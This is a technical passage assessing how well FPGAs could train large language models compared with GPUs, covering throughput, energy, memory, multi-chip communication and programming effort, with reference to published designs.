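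Those cards are now nine years old. An H100 at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier sustains about 400 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, which matches about 280 DarkFPGA boards. The VU9P has no tensor blocks, so this ratio is a fair guide for the ordinary large FPGAs already in use, but it overstates the gap for a chip like the Stratix 10 NX, which has them.

More recent work has mostly targeted smaller devices. Ding, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LocalTrain*, trained a four-layer network on a KV260, a board that drew about 4 watts. Each layer learns from the errors of its own small classifier, so no error signal has to travel back through the network. This avoids one of the two backward multiplications in the convolutional layers. The design still sustained only 30% of its peak throughput. In the first layer, each set of results takes 36 steps of arithmetic, but moving eight full tiles of results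 out of the multiplier array takes 128 transfers, so the multipliers sit idle. The circuit also filled 85% of the chip's main memory blocks while using 47% of its DSP blocks, which left many multipliers without memory to supply them with data.

In one reported case, an FPGA trained a model about four times as fast as a GPU. Luo and colleagues cite this 2019 design by Nakahara and others, which trained an image classifier on the same VU9P at 4,878 images per second, compared with DarkFPGA's 387. The design removed over 90% of the weights and half the activations during training and skipped the multiplications they would have needed. GPUs handle such irregular gaps poorly, so this is a real advantage of custom circuits. It is unclear whether the method would help with a large language model. A small classifier has many more weights than it needs to sort photographs into ten classes, and developers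 still train large models mostly with dense matrices.

### Energy is a separate claim

Researchers who train models on FPGAs tend to stress energy rather than speed. A slow chip can still use less energy per job if it draws little enough power. DarkFPGA took 6.2 times as long as the GPU but drew 13.5 watts to the GPU's 217, so it used 4.5 joules per batch to the GPU's 11.6. That saving would help a state that wanted to hide a cluster's power consumption, but it would not reduce the number of chips required.

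DarkFPGA's energy saving also disappears in a comparison with a newer GPU. DarkFPGA performed about 105 billion 8-bit operations per joule, counting only the 13.5 watts drawn by the FPGA chip itself. An H100 drawing its full 700 watts at 40% utilisation performs about 565 billion operations per joule, and these are 16-bit operations, which take more energy than 8-bit ones.

Even compared with old GPUs, the FPGA was not always more energy-efficient. On its smallest network, the 2019 design did 7.9 billion operations per joule and the Titan XP did 3.7 billion, with batches of 40. On the largest network, the GPU did 13.5 billion and the FPGA 9.5 billion. Venkataramanaiah and colleagues attribute this to the FPGA board's memory, which had a thirtieth of the GPU's bandwidth. Their power figures for the FPGA are estimates from design software.

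Ding and colleagues report that the KV260 used 40% less energy than the Jetson on CIFAR-10, but both devices were running the same integer-only method, for which the Jetson had no optimised routines. In ordinary FP32, which suited it better, the Jetson trained the same layers almost four times as fast as the FPGA (1,198 seconds against 4,672) and used about 10% less energy (17.6 kilojoules against 19.6), though its accuracy was about two percentage points lower, at 74.4%. The energy difference may not mean much, because the power sensors on the two boards cover different components, but that doesn't explain the gap in speed.

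Transformers, the networks behind language models, show a similar trade-off between speed and energy. *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (2025) reports training one on an FPGA running at 100 MHz. Training was slower than on an RTX 3090 gaming GPU, but the GPU used about 1.3 times as much energy.

Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, explain why such results vary so much. An FPGA saves energy when data passes directly from one circuit to the next instead of going through external memory. The saving can disappear if the design leaves units idle or keeps fetching data from outside the chip. Transformers make this more likely because they need so much memory bandwidth.

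### Why few people train on FPGAs

In their survey, Xu and colleagues conclude that full training on FPGAs is less common than other uses. For *Recent Developments in Transformer Inference Deployment on FPGA Platforms*, Blankestijn, Odyurt and Yousefzadeh (2026) collected 108 papers on transformers and FPGAs from 2024 and the first five months of 2025, and used a keyword filter to set aside 12 as mainly about training. The filter was crude and the search terms favoured inference, but the imbalance is large.

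*Challenges in Energy-Efficient Deep Neural Network Training with FPGA* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes two main obstacles. The first is that few people have the skills to design both neural networks and circuits. The second is the order of the calculation. During inference, data moves through the layers in one direction, so an FPGA can work like an assembly line and discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. During training, the chip has to keep each layer's inputs until the backward pass uses them, and the wait differs from layer to layer. A designer can keep more of this data on the chip, which takes up space that could hold multipliers, or send it to external memory and risk leaving the multipliers idle. The best compromise depends on the network and the chip.

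*FPDeep* (2019) describes an assembly line for training convolutional networks, in which each FPGA in a chain handles its own part of the network. Luo and colleagues estimate its speed at about 1 trillion operations per second per chip on ten older Xilinx FPGAs. At that rate, the whole chain would run at roughly a fortieth of the speed of one H100 at 40% utilisation. Tao and colleagues point out that FPDeep can only train networks in which each layer feeds the next one and no other. Transformers have connections that skip over layers, so FPDeep in that form could not train them.

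Small university teams built most of these designs. A state with hundreds of engineers might do much better, and DarkFPGA's 86% shows how well a circuit can perform once it is built. The hard part would be filling the rest of the chip without losing clock speed. Every training design described here ran at 100 to 240 MHz, while GPUs run at well over 1,000 MHz.

### Why fast inference does not carry over

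FPGAs have beaten data-centre GPUs at inference several times, but this does not mean they train well too. The best-known case is Microsoft's Project Brainwave, which ran neural networks for the company's online services. Fowers, Ovtcharov and colleagues (2018), in *A Configurable Cloud-Scale DNN Processor for Real-Time AI*, configured a Stratix 10 FPGA with 96,000 multiply-accumulate units for very narrow floating-point numbers. Handling one request at a time, it sustained up to 35.9 TFLOPS on large recurrent networks, more than ten times the speed of GPUs under the same condition.

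Brainwave's designers wanted to answer a single request as quickly as possible, so they built the processor around multiplying a matrix by a vector and left out circuits for multiplying two matrices. They also kept a model's weights permanently in the chip's own memory blocks. Training, by contrast, multiplies matrices by matrices and changes the weights at every step. Fowers and colleagues say that the GPU approach of batching works well for training. They add that only one of their techniques depends on reconfigurable logic, and that the others would work in a fixed chip with a faster clock.

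Later designs, such as DFX, applied the same idea to language models. DFX is a 2022 system of four Alveo U280 cards, with cores optimised for producing one token at a time. According to *A Survey on Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2024), it averaged 3.8 times the throughput of a comparable GPU system. *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024) puts its speed at about 120 tokens per second on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, so the four cards together sustained about 120 × 2 × (1.5 × 10^9) = 0.36 trillion operations per second. DFX therefore outperformed the GPU system at a quarter of the arithmetic rate that one DarkFPGA board reached in training.

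This is possible because generating text for one user involves very little arithmetic for each byte read from memory. To produce a token, the chip has to read every weight, and it uses each weight once. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describe the limit with the roofline model:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

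Nvidia's A100, the accelerator before the H100, has a 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOPS and reads up to 1,935 gigabytes per second from memory. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token, or one operation per byte. At batch size one, the A100 therefore can't exceed about 1.9 TFLOPS, or 0.6% of its peak. It has to process about 160 tokens together before all its arithmetic units can be busy, and training batches are far larger than that.

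FlightLLM is the FPGA design with the strongest reported result against a modern accelerator. Patel and Singh credit it with 1.2 times the throughput of an A100 at batch size one, running on a Versal VHK158 card. The A100 has 2.4 times the card's memory bandwidth, which is 819 gigabytes per second. Its lead in arithmetic is much larger, at 624 INT8 TOPS against about 51 for the card, an estimate that applies the formula used for other Versal chips to the card's 7,392 DSP blocks. Generating text for one user depends mainly on memory bandwidth, where the FPGA is closest to the A100.

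In *FlightLLM* (2024), the designers made up the remaining difference by removing some of the model's weights, storing the others in an average of 3.5 bits, and building circuits that read this compressed form directly. On an older U280 card, a plain version of the same model ran at only 70% of the speed of a V100S, a GPU from the generation before the A100. This kind of compression works on a finished model, but Tao and colleagues warn that many such methods badly damage a network if applied during training.

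The VHK158 figures in the A100 comparison come from a simulator, though FlightLLM's designers did run the U280 version on real hardware. GPU software also soon overtook FlightLLM in speed. The designers report that gpt-fast, released in November 2023, generated 196.8 tokens per second on an A100 with 4-bit weights, compared with FlightLLM's simulated 92.5, though FlightLLM remained 2.9 times as energy-efficient. Both chips did little arithmetic, at most 2.6 trillion operations per second on the GPU. FlightLLM's lead over the GPUs shrank at larger batch sizes, which the designers attribute to the GPUs' greater bandwidth and larger number of faster computing units.

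Boutros and colleagues measured this effect across batch sizes, comparing the Stratix 10 NX with two Nvidia GPUs of similar age: the T4, a small card for inference, and the larger V100. With batches of 6, the FPGA was on average 24 times as fast as the T4 and 12 times as fast as the V100. With batches of 32, it was about 5 times as fast as the T4 and twice as fast as the V100. With batches of 256, it was still 1.6 times as fast as the T4 but 30% slower than the V100.

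The FPGA's speed hardly changed. The GPUs went from 1.5% and 3% of their peak speeds at a batch size of six to 13% and 18% at 256. These figures are still low, partly because of the choice of networks. In a recurrent network, each step has to wait for the previous one, and the GPU's matrix units must exchange partial results through memory before they can continue. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, in large matrix multiplications that keep a GPU much busier.

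The most favourable evidence for FPGAs in that study comes from plain matrix multiplication, the operation GPUs do best. The Stratix 10 NX roughly matched the T4 on square matrices from 512 to 3,072 numbers wide, even though Boutros and colleagues had not designed their circuit for the task. Larger matrices would not fit in the FPGA's on-chip memory. The T4 reached less than 40% of its 130 TOPS peak on matrices up to 4,096 numbers wide, even when it did not have to rearrange the data into the layout its matrix units require. An FPGA built for AI can therefore roughly match a small GPU of its generation on the kind of arithmetic that dominates training.

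## Memory and the links between chips

The Stratix 10 NX kept up with Nvidia's T4 only on matrices that fit in the FPGA's on-chip memory. A large language model is thousands of times too big for that memory. Training one therefore also depends on how much data the card's other memory can hold, how fast the chip can read it, and how fast chips can exchange data.

An FPGA card can have three kinds of memory. The memory blocks inside the chip are the fastest but hold only tens of megabytes in total. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds up to 32 gigabytes on the large FPGAs compared earlier. Ordinary memory modules on the board can add more capacity, but they are much slower. For the Agilex 7 M-Series, Altera lists a peak bandwidth of 820 gigabytes per second for the HBM and 179 for the modules.

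### What training has to store

Developers commonly train language models with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. In ordinary mixed-precision training, the chip multiplies matrices in a 16-bit format but applies the updates to a 32-bit copy of the weights, so that small changes don't vanish. Each parameter then takes up 16 bytes:

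| Stored value | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Weight used for multiplication (16-bit) | 2 |
| Gradient (16-bit) | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weight (32-bit) | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient (32-bit) | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient (32-bit) | 4 |
| Total training state | 16 |

At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 1.12 terabytes. That would completely fill 35 FPGA cards with 32 GB each, or 14 H100s. Nvidia lists 12 petabytes of memory for a data centre with 40,000 of its newer Rubin GPUs, or about 300 GB each, so four of them could hold the same training state. Running the finished model takes only 140 GB for its 16-bit weights, which fit on five FPGA cards.

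Activations stored for the backward pass need memory too. Suppose the model has 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 numbers per token. Storing only the input to each layer takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 1.3 megabytes per token, which comes to 5.2 GB for a text of 4,000 tokens. The chip then recomputes everything else inside a layer when the backward pass reaches it. This repeats the forward pass and raises the total arithmetic by a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight.

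According to AMD, the Alveo V80 has a slot for a 32 GB memory module. Filling it doubles the card's capacity and cuts the minimum number of cards from 35 to 18. A standard module delivers only about 25 gigabytes per second, but that is enough for the running averages and the precise weights, which training uses just once per step. Reading and rewriting a full module takes about 2.6 seconds, which is short compared with the arithmetic for a large batch on such a slow chip. Memory capacity is therefore a fairly weak obstacle, especially as the arithmetic would require far more than 35 cards anyway.

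The V80's on-chip memory blocks hold only 673 megabits, or 84 megabytes, enough for the training state of about 5 million parameters. Keeping that state on-chip for the whole 70-billion-parameter model would take more than 13,000 V80s. Xu and colleagues cite limited on-chip memory and lower peak speed as reasons why full training on FPGAs is uncommon.

### When memory limits the speed

A chip that stores its model in HBM or on the board has to keep fetching data. The roofline model, which Patel and Singh apply to inference, also shows when this slows training down. Its two limits, the peak arithmetic rate and the memory bandwidth times the operations per byte, are equal when

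operations per byte = peak arithmetic rate / memory bandwidth

Memory limits a chip's speed until the workload reaches a break-even number of operations per byte, beyond which arithmetic is the limit. In 16-bit training, the V80 can multiply no faster than its 32-bit rate of 17.5 TFLOPS, and its HBM delivers 820 gigabytes per second, so its break-even point is about 21 operations per byte. For an H100, with 989 TFLOPS and 3,350 gigabytes per second, it is about 295. The FPGA needs to reuse its data less because its arithmetic is so much slower.

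Large matrix multiplications easily exceed both values if the chip works in blocks. Suppose it keeps a square block of results on-chip, b numbers wide and b numbers high. It repeatedly reads b activations and b weights, multiplies every activation by every weight, and adds the products to the block. Each round moves 2b numbers, or 4b bytes at 16 bits, and performs b² multiply-accumulates, or 2b² operations. The ratio is

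2b² / 4b = b / 2 operations per byte.

A block 1,024 numbers wide gives 512 operations per byte. Its results, stored at 32 bits each, take up about 4 megabytes, or 5% of the V80's on-chip memory.

Other parts of the job involve very little arithmetic per byte. An Adam update reads 14 bytes per parameter and writes 14 back, but takes only about a dozen operations, or 0.43 per byte. Generating text for one user takes about one operation per byte. The roofline model gives these upper limits, in TFLOPS:

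| Task | Operations per byte | Alveo V80 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large matrices | 512 | 17.5 | 989 |
| Generating text for one user | 1 | 0.82 | 3.35 |
| Adam update | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.4 |

The H100's advantage over the FPGA is 57-fold in large matrix multiplications but only fourfold in tasks limited by memory bandwidth. Training a language model on large batches consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. An FPGA card with HBM has enough bandwidth for these, so faster memory would do little to close the gap.

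Small batches make memory more important, because the chip has to update the weights after every few examples. In *FPGA-based Low-Batch Training Accelerator for Modern CNNs Featuring High Bandwidth Memory*, Venkataramanaiah, Suh and colleagues (2020) tested how much HBM helps by putting the same training circuit on two Intel FPGAs. One was a Stratix 10 GX with DDR3, an older type of memory module, at 16.9 gigabytes per second. The other was a Stratix 10 MX with HBM2 at 512 gigabytes per second. Both trained two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in batches of two.

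With DDR3, external memory took up 47% of the training time. HBM2 cut that part to about a quarter of its former length, making training overall about 1.5 times as fast. Energy efficiency improved 1.4 times on one network and 1.7 times on the other. These gains are small for a 30-fold increase in bandwidth, but even eliminating the memory time entirely would have made training only 1.9 times as fast. Most of the remaining time went on arithmetic, in a circuit that used about a quarter of the MX chip's DSP blocks. Its 1,024 multiply-accumulate units, running at 185 MHz, could reach only 0.38 TFLOPS. A larger circuit would have made better use of the HBM2.

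Venkataramanaiah and colleagues also compared the MX chip with a V100 GPU. The FPGA was faster with batches of two and four images, and the GPU was faster with batches of eight and 16. At a batch size of two, the FPGA was 4.5 times as energy-efficient on one network and 9.7 times on the other. The researchers measured power on real boards but took the FPGA's speed from a simulation of the circuit. As with the 2019 design, the FPGA was faster only with batches far smaller than those used for large language models.

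### Training inside the chip

Some researchers avoid the bandwidth problem by shrinking the model until its weights fit in on-chip memory. Tian, Lu and colleagues, in *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization*, describe what they call the first FPGA accelerator for training transformers. They used an AMD Alveo U50, which has 28.4 megabytes of on-chip memory. Compression reduced their models from 36.7 to 93.5 megabytes in FP32, or about 9 to 23 million parameters, to between 1.2 and 1.8 megabytes. The design keeps all the compressed weights and their gradients on-chip and sends some activations to external memory.

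The method replaces each large weight matrix with several small arrays. A typical matrix in these models is 768 by 768 and contains 589,824 numbers. The design stores six arrays instead, with 4,896 numbers in total. Multiplying these arrays together in the right order would produce the full matrix, but the chip never does this. It combines three of them into a thin matrix L, with 768 rows and 12 columns, and the other three into R, with 12 rows and 768 columns. It then passes the activations x through both:

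y = L(Rx)

For a text of 32 tokens, this takes 22.5 times fewer operations than multiplying by the full matrix. In the backward pass, the chip computes gradients for the six small arrays and updates them directly. Tian and colleagues used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, so they had no running averages to store.

The method limits what each layer can represent. An ordinary matrix of this size can combine its 768 inputs in 768 independent ways, but here everything passes through the 12 numbers between R and L. Compression didn't reduce accuracy in the tests, where models learned to classify requests from airline customers and label the important words. They scored between 95% and 98% with or without it. But compressed models with two, four and six transformer blocks also scored about the same as each other, so the task evidently needs too little capacity to show how much accuracy compression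 would lose on a harder one.

The FPGA reportedly used 30 to 51 times less memory than uncompressed training on an RTX 3090 gaming GPU, but the GPU figure includes software framework overhead. Without that overhead, compression cut the GPU's own memory use by a factor of 2.3 to 4.2, and the FPGA's tighter memory management reduced memory use by a further factor of 1.5 to 2.7. The FPGA took over four times as long as the uncompressed GPU version to go through the training data, according to timings from design software.

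Compression suits an FPGA better than a GPU. The many small multiplications in the compressed models left much of the GPU idle, and it took almost three times as long to run them as the uncompressed ones. The FPGA took only about 1.5 times as long as the GPU on the same compressed models.

If a 50-fold compression worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, the training state would shrink to about 22 GB and fit on one V80. But the model would contain only 1.4 billion stored numbers, and it is unclear whether it would perform like a 70-billion-parameter model or an ordinary one with 1.4 billion. Tian and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, and their largest model was about 3,000 times smaller. A state could not plan a large training run around this method without first testing it at much larger sizes.

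*NeuronFabric* (Ukladchikov, 2026) describes an even smaller attempt, a transformer with 334,000 parameters meant to train entirely inside an FPGA. So far it exists only as software on ordinary computers. The intended chip, on AMD's ZCU102 board, has about 4 megabytes of on-chip memory. In FP32, the weights and Adam's two running averages take 12 bytes per parameter, which would fill that memory completely. Storing the weights in BF16 reduces the total to 10 bytes per parameter, or 3.34 megabytes, and leaves about 660 kilobytes for activations. The design needs less than the usual 16 bytes per parameter because it keeps no second copy of the weights and applies each gradient immediately instead of storing it.

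Training without the precise copy did little harm in this test. After training on 80,000 short passages of Shakespeare, the BF16 version had a loss of 1.543 on unseen text, compared with 1.522 for FP32. It produced text laid out like a play, with characters' names and many invented words. Ukladchikov kept the vocabulary to 256 symbols to save memory. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, closer to a modern language model's, the table that turns tokens into numbers would be about 26 times as large as this entire model.

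*Hardware acceleration for ultra-fast Neural Network training on FPGA* (2025), a paper on reconstructing medical scans, checks its circuit by placing 16 nodes of a network on an Alveo U250 and comparing the results with a Python version. Projects of this size can be useful in small devices, but they provide almost no evidence about training large models.

### Splitting a model across chips

A model whose training state needs 35 cards has to be divided among them, and each way of dividing it requires the chips to exchange different data.

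In data parallelism, every chip holds the whole model and trains on different examples. The chips exchange gradients once per step and then all make the same update. The chips communicate least often this way, but each one must store the full training state. In layer parallelism, also called pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers. It passes activations to the next chip in the forward pass and error signals to the previous chip in the backward pass. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each layer. Each one multiplies by part of the weight matrix, and the chips must combine their partial results several times per layer.

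*FPDeep*, which trains convolutional networks on a chain of FPGAs, combines layer and tensor parallelism. A chip can hold several layers, or several chips can share one, so that all the chips do about the same amount of work. Its designers found it better to store weights that didn't fit on a chip in the spare on-chip memory of other FPGAs in the chain than in the chip's own external memory. The convolutional layers therefore needed no external memory.

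Part of this saving comes from convolution, in which each output pixel depends on a small patch of the previous layer. The next chip can start before the previous layer is finished, and the chips store activations only briefly. Transformers offer less room for this because attention lets later tokens draw on earlier ones. The backward pass for an early token therefore depends on the tokens after it, so the chips have to keep activations for at least a whole text.

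Connecting the FPGAs in a chain worked better than connecting them in a grid for all but the smallest clusters. In one example, a chip with ten ports could use five for each of its two neighbours in a chain, but only two for each of its five neighbours in a grid. With links of 150 gigabits per second, the speed grew in proportion to the number of FPGAs up to 56 for one neural network, 70 for another and 83 for a third. Beyond that, the links were too slow. With links of 250 gigabits per second, the limit rose to about 100 FPGAs. FPDeep tested the circuit on eight boards and used the results to check a simulator, which then produced the figures for larger clusters.

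*A High Energy-Efficiency Multi-core Neuromorphic Architecture for Deep SNN Training* (2024) describes five FPGA boards with HBM, connected by Ethernet. Together they trained a spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, on 1,176 examples of 11 hand gestures. The basic arrangement works, but one small GPU could easily handle this task.

### The time to exchange data

FPGAs are well suited to exchanging data, since telecoms and network equipment are among their main markets. They contain many transceivers, which are circuits that send and receive data over fast serial links. The V80's chip has up to 60 that run at 56 gigabits per second, plus 68 slower ones. The card's network ports use only some of this capacity. AMD's *Alveo V80 Data Center Accelerator Cards Data Sheet* (2024) lists 800 gigabits per second (100 gigabytes per second) for the card. A state that designed its own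 boards could connect more of the transceivers.

*ACCL+* (2023) describes an open-source library that lets FPGAs send data directly to each other, without a processor in between, and combine it along the way. Its developers tested it on a cluster with 100-gigabit-per-second links, but not for training.

A common way to add up gradients is to arrange the chips in a ring. With N chips, each divides its gradients into N parts. In the first N − 1 rounds, every chip sends one part to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes on the sum in the next round. After that, each part has a complete total on one chip, and another N − 1 rounds carry the totals to all the others. If S is the size of the gradients and B the speed of each link, the exchange takes

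T = 2 × (N − 1)/N × S/B

The factor (N − 1)/N is never more than 1, so the time barely grows as the ring gets longer, apart from the small delay in starting each round.

To apply this to the 70-billion-parameter model, suppose there are 100 copies of it, each spread over 40 V80s, and a batch contains 4 million tokens. Each copy then processes ten texts of 4,000 tokens per step. Its 40 cards form five stages of 16 layers each, with eight cards sharing each layer. Each card holds 1.75 billion parameters, which take up 28 GB, leaving 4 GB for activations.

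If the cards reach 40% of their peak speed, each sustains 7 TFLOPS. That is generous, given how far published FPGA designs fall short of their chips' peaks. With eight operations per parameter per token, the arithmetic for one step takes

8 × (1.75 × 10^9) × 40,000 / (7 × 10^12) = 80 seconds.

The table shows how much data each card has to send during the same step. To combine partial results, the cards exchange data twice per layer in the forward pass, twice in the backward pass and twice more when they recompute activations.

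| What the cards exchange | Data sent per card | Time at 800 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Partial results, among the eight cards sharing a layer | 110 GB | 1.1 seconds |
| Activations and error signals, between stages | 1.3 GB | 0.01 seconds |
| Gradients, between the 100 copies | 6.9 GB | 0.07 seconds |

Altogether, the exchange takes about 1.2 seconds, or 1.5% as long as the arithmetic. At 100 gigabits per second, the speed of the ACCL+ cluster, it would take about 9.5 seconds, which is still tolerable. The links are more than fast enough because the chips compute so slowly. H100s in the same arrangement, sustaining 400 TFLOPS each, would finish the arithmetic in 1.4 seconds. Exchanging data at 800 gigabits per second would take almost as long, so GPU servers need much faster links between their chips.

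In this example, waiting takes far longer than sending data. The last of the five stages is idle until the first text reaches it, and the first stage is idle at the end of the forward pass until error signals come back. With ten texts and five stages, this adds four turns to every ten, or about 32 seconds per step. Adding more copies to speed up training makes the problem worse, because each copy gets fewer texts from the same batch.

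FPDeep avoids most of this waiting by starting the next batch before the last updates from the previous one are complete, so a few examples use slightly outdated weights. With batches of about 1,000 images on 100 FPGAs, this affected only the first five images, and the network learned about as quickly as usual. With ten texts per copy, outdated weights would affect a much larger share of each batch, so the same method might do more harm.

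Tests on real hardware also suggest that FPGAs can handle the exchange of gradients efficiently. In *FPGA-based AI Smart NICs for Scalable Distributed AI Training Systems*, Ma, Georganas and colleagues (2022) attached an Intel FPGA to each of six servers. The servers' ordinary processors trained the neural network, while the FPGAs added up the gradients in a ring and compressed them to about a quarter of their size using block floating point. The FPGAs' 40-gigabit-per-second links ran at almost their full rate, and training was 1.6 times as fast as with conventional network cards on 100-gigabit-per-second links.

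The gain came partly from freeing the processors from network work and partly from compression. When each server processed four times as many examples per step, arithmetic took up most of the time, compression made no difference, and the gain fell to 1.1 times. A mathematical model that matched the measurements to within 3% predicts that, with 32 servers, the gain would be 2.5 times for the smaller batches and 1.4 times for the larger ones. The added circuits took up 1.2% of the FPGA's logic, 6.1% of its memory blocks and 0.5% of its DSP blocks, so a training FPGA could include them and lose very little arithmetic capacity.

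Distance would be a bigger problem for a state that split its cluster among several sites to hide it. In *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, Shah and Blier (2026) write that data-centre links carry 400 gigabits per second or more with delays of a few microseconds, while delays on long-distance connections run to tens or hundreds of milliseconds. They propose placing V80s at the edge of a long-distance network to add up model updates from different cities, so that each site receives one combined stream instead of many. The cards' HBM would hold partial sums until the slower updates arrived. Here too, the FPGAs support the training while other chips do the arithmetic.

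By the ring formula, two sites training the 70-billion-parameter model would each have to send 140 GB of gradients per step. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, that takes 112 seconds, as long as the arithmetic and waiting in the example combined. Shah and Blier describe several established ways to reduce this traffic, such as compressing the updates or letting each site take many steps before it sends any. If the two sites exchanged updates only once every 50 steps, the connection would add about 2% to the training time, though the copies of the model would diverge between exchanges.

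## The work of programming FPGAs for training

Researchers who train models on GPUs write the model in a Python library such as PyTorch, where a layer takes a line or two. PyTorch then runs ready-made programs (kernels) that Nvidia and others have written for each operation. FPGAs have no comparable library for training, so engineers have to build the circuits themselves, as they did for DarkFPGA and the other published designs.

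### From PyTorch to a working circuit

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. In PyTorch, the line `y = x @ w` multiplies a layer's activations X by its weights W. When the researcher calls `loss.backward()`, PyTorch runs the backward pass, which computes XᵀG to get the weight gradients and GWᵀ to get the error signal for the layer below. G is the error signal from the layer above, and ᵀ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped.

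GPU libraries handle this swap automatically, but an FPGA designer has to plan for it. If the on-chip memory holds each row of W side by side, the circuit can read a whole row in one clock cycle. Reading a column takes a separate cycle for every number in it, which would leave most of the multipliers idle for part of the training step. The designer can keep a second, rearranged copy of W, or spread the numbers across memory blocks so that both rows and columns are quick to read.

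A common circuit for matrix multiplication is a systolic array, a grid of identical cells. In every clock cycle, each cell takes one number from its left neighbour and one from the neighbour above, multiplies them, and adds the product to its own running total. It then passes the two numbers on to the right and downwards. When all the numbers have gone through, each cell holds one entry of the result. A grid of 32 by 32 cells does 1,024 multiply-accumulates per cycle.

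*SPMW* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simplified version of this array in about 30 lines of C++ for high-level synthesis (HLS). The code for one cell looks like an ordinary loop, but annotations called pragmas control what hardware the HLS software builds from it. One pragma makes a cell start a new multiplication every cycle, and another creates a separate copy of the cell for every position in the grid. In a hardware description language, the engineer would also have to specify the registers and what happens in them each cycle.

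The engineer first compiles the C++ as an ordinary program and checks its results against a version known to be correct. The HLS software then generates the hardware description, and a simulator runs it cycle by cycle, which is much slower than running the compiled program. Next, synthesis software translates the description into the chip's blocks, ready for place and route.

A circuit can give the right answers in simulation and still fail at this stage. *FPGAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. The code created separate hardware for every pass through every loop, and the software could not find room on the chip for all the wires.

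A circuit that fits on the chip may still be too slow for its target clock speed. Engineers call the work of fixing this "timing closure". In *Exploring and optimizing the Vivado Flow on large FPGA designs*, Kachkachi (2026) tried to run a circuit for a particle detector at 160 MHz, which gives each signal 6.25 nanoseconds to arrive. The circuit used less than a fifth of a mid-size chip's lookup tables. Kachkachi tried 260 combinations of the preset strategies in AMD's design software, Vivado, and none met the target. In the best case, the slowest signal arrived 0.42 nanoseconds late. The solution was to split a long chain of logic in the circuit into shorter steps with registers between them, after which the slowest signal arrived 0.2 nanoseconds early.

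The effect on the clock also makes it hard to tell from the code which version of a circuit will be faster. *HLSClaw* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a small sparse-matrix routine. One takes only 1,990 cycles, but its slowest signal takes 9.35 nanoseconds, so each cycle must last that long and the routine finishes in 18.6 microseconds. The other takes 3,506 cycles of 3.19 nanoseconds each and finishes in 11.2 microseconds.

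Once the timing is right, the software writes the configuration file and the engineer loads it onto the card. The server's ordinary processor also needs a program that sends data to the card, starts the circuit and collects the results.

### Hours for each build

Place and route takes up most of the time needed to generate a configuration file, according to *Analytical Model of Memory-Bound Applications Compiled with High Level Synthesis* (Dávila-Guzmán, Gran Tejero and colleagues, 2020). The total time varies widely. Kachkachi's final build took 13 minutes on the mid-size chip, but one of the 260 earlier combinations ran for more than 16 hours.

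Builds take longer on large chips. Wang and colleagues report three to five hours per build on an Alveo U200 card, which has essentially the same chip as DarkFPGA. *StreamBlocks* (2021) gives the same range for the similar Alveo U250. Wang and colleagues were building small test circuits, so a training design that filled the chip would probably take even longer.

On a GPU, the equivalent step often takes about a second. Many developers write GPU kernels in Triton, a language based on Python. *InCoder-32B* (2026) explains that a Triton function compiles the first time it runs, and later calls reuse the compiled code. *Trident* (2026) reports that the first run of a very simple kernel on an Nvidia H800, including compilation, took 0.42 seconds with PyTorch's standard compiler and 0.84 seconds with Trident's own. A three-hour FPGA build takes over 10,000 times as long. Complex GPU kernels compile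 more slowly than this one, but an engineer can still try dozens of versions in a day, compared with two or three on a large FPGA.

Running many builds at once helps if the engineer already knows which versions to try, but not if each attempt depends on the result of the last one. The StreamBlocks team had about a week's worth of builds for each test program and finished them in a day by running 20 at a time on three servers. Faster software can also save some time. *An Open-Source Fast Parallel Routing Approach for Commercial FPGAs* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that finds routes for the wires twice as fast as Vivado, although routing is only one part of the build.

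The number of builds a large cluster needs depends on how many different designs it runs, not on how many chips it has. The same configuration file works on every card of the same model, so 4,000 identical cards running the same circuit need no more builds than a single card would. A state that collected whatever FPGAs it could find would need a separate build, and probably separate tuning, for each model of chip.

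### What training needs beyond inference

Training is harder than inference to move to new hardware, even from one kind of GPU to another. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) describes how Meta moved the training of its recommendation models from Nvidia GPUs to AMD GPUs with almost the same peak speed. Meta had been using AMD GPUs for inference since 2024. For training, it also needed kernels for the backward pass and for optimizers, and a network that could keep many chips synchronized. Tuning the software and the models for the new chips made training up to 1.5 times as fast as it was with a direct translation of the existing code.

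*Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan et al., 2025) lists 568 PyTorch operations that Meta wanted to support on its own accelerator, after leaving out those that did not suit the chip or were hard to test. A state training one kind of language model would need perhaps a few dozen, but almost all of those would also need a backward version.

The backward version can be a very different calculation. For example, softmax turns a row of scores into probabilities p that add up to 1. If g is the error signal for those probabilities, the gradient for score i is

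pᵢ × (gᵢ − Σⱼ gⱼpⱼ).

The sum covers the whole row, so the circuit has to read every value in the row before it can output the first gradient. Designers of inference circuits have no reason to build such a circuit. *AIE4ML* (2025), for instance, presents a tool that turns complete neural networks into programs for AMD's AI Engines, but only for inference, and leaves support for more operations to future work.

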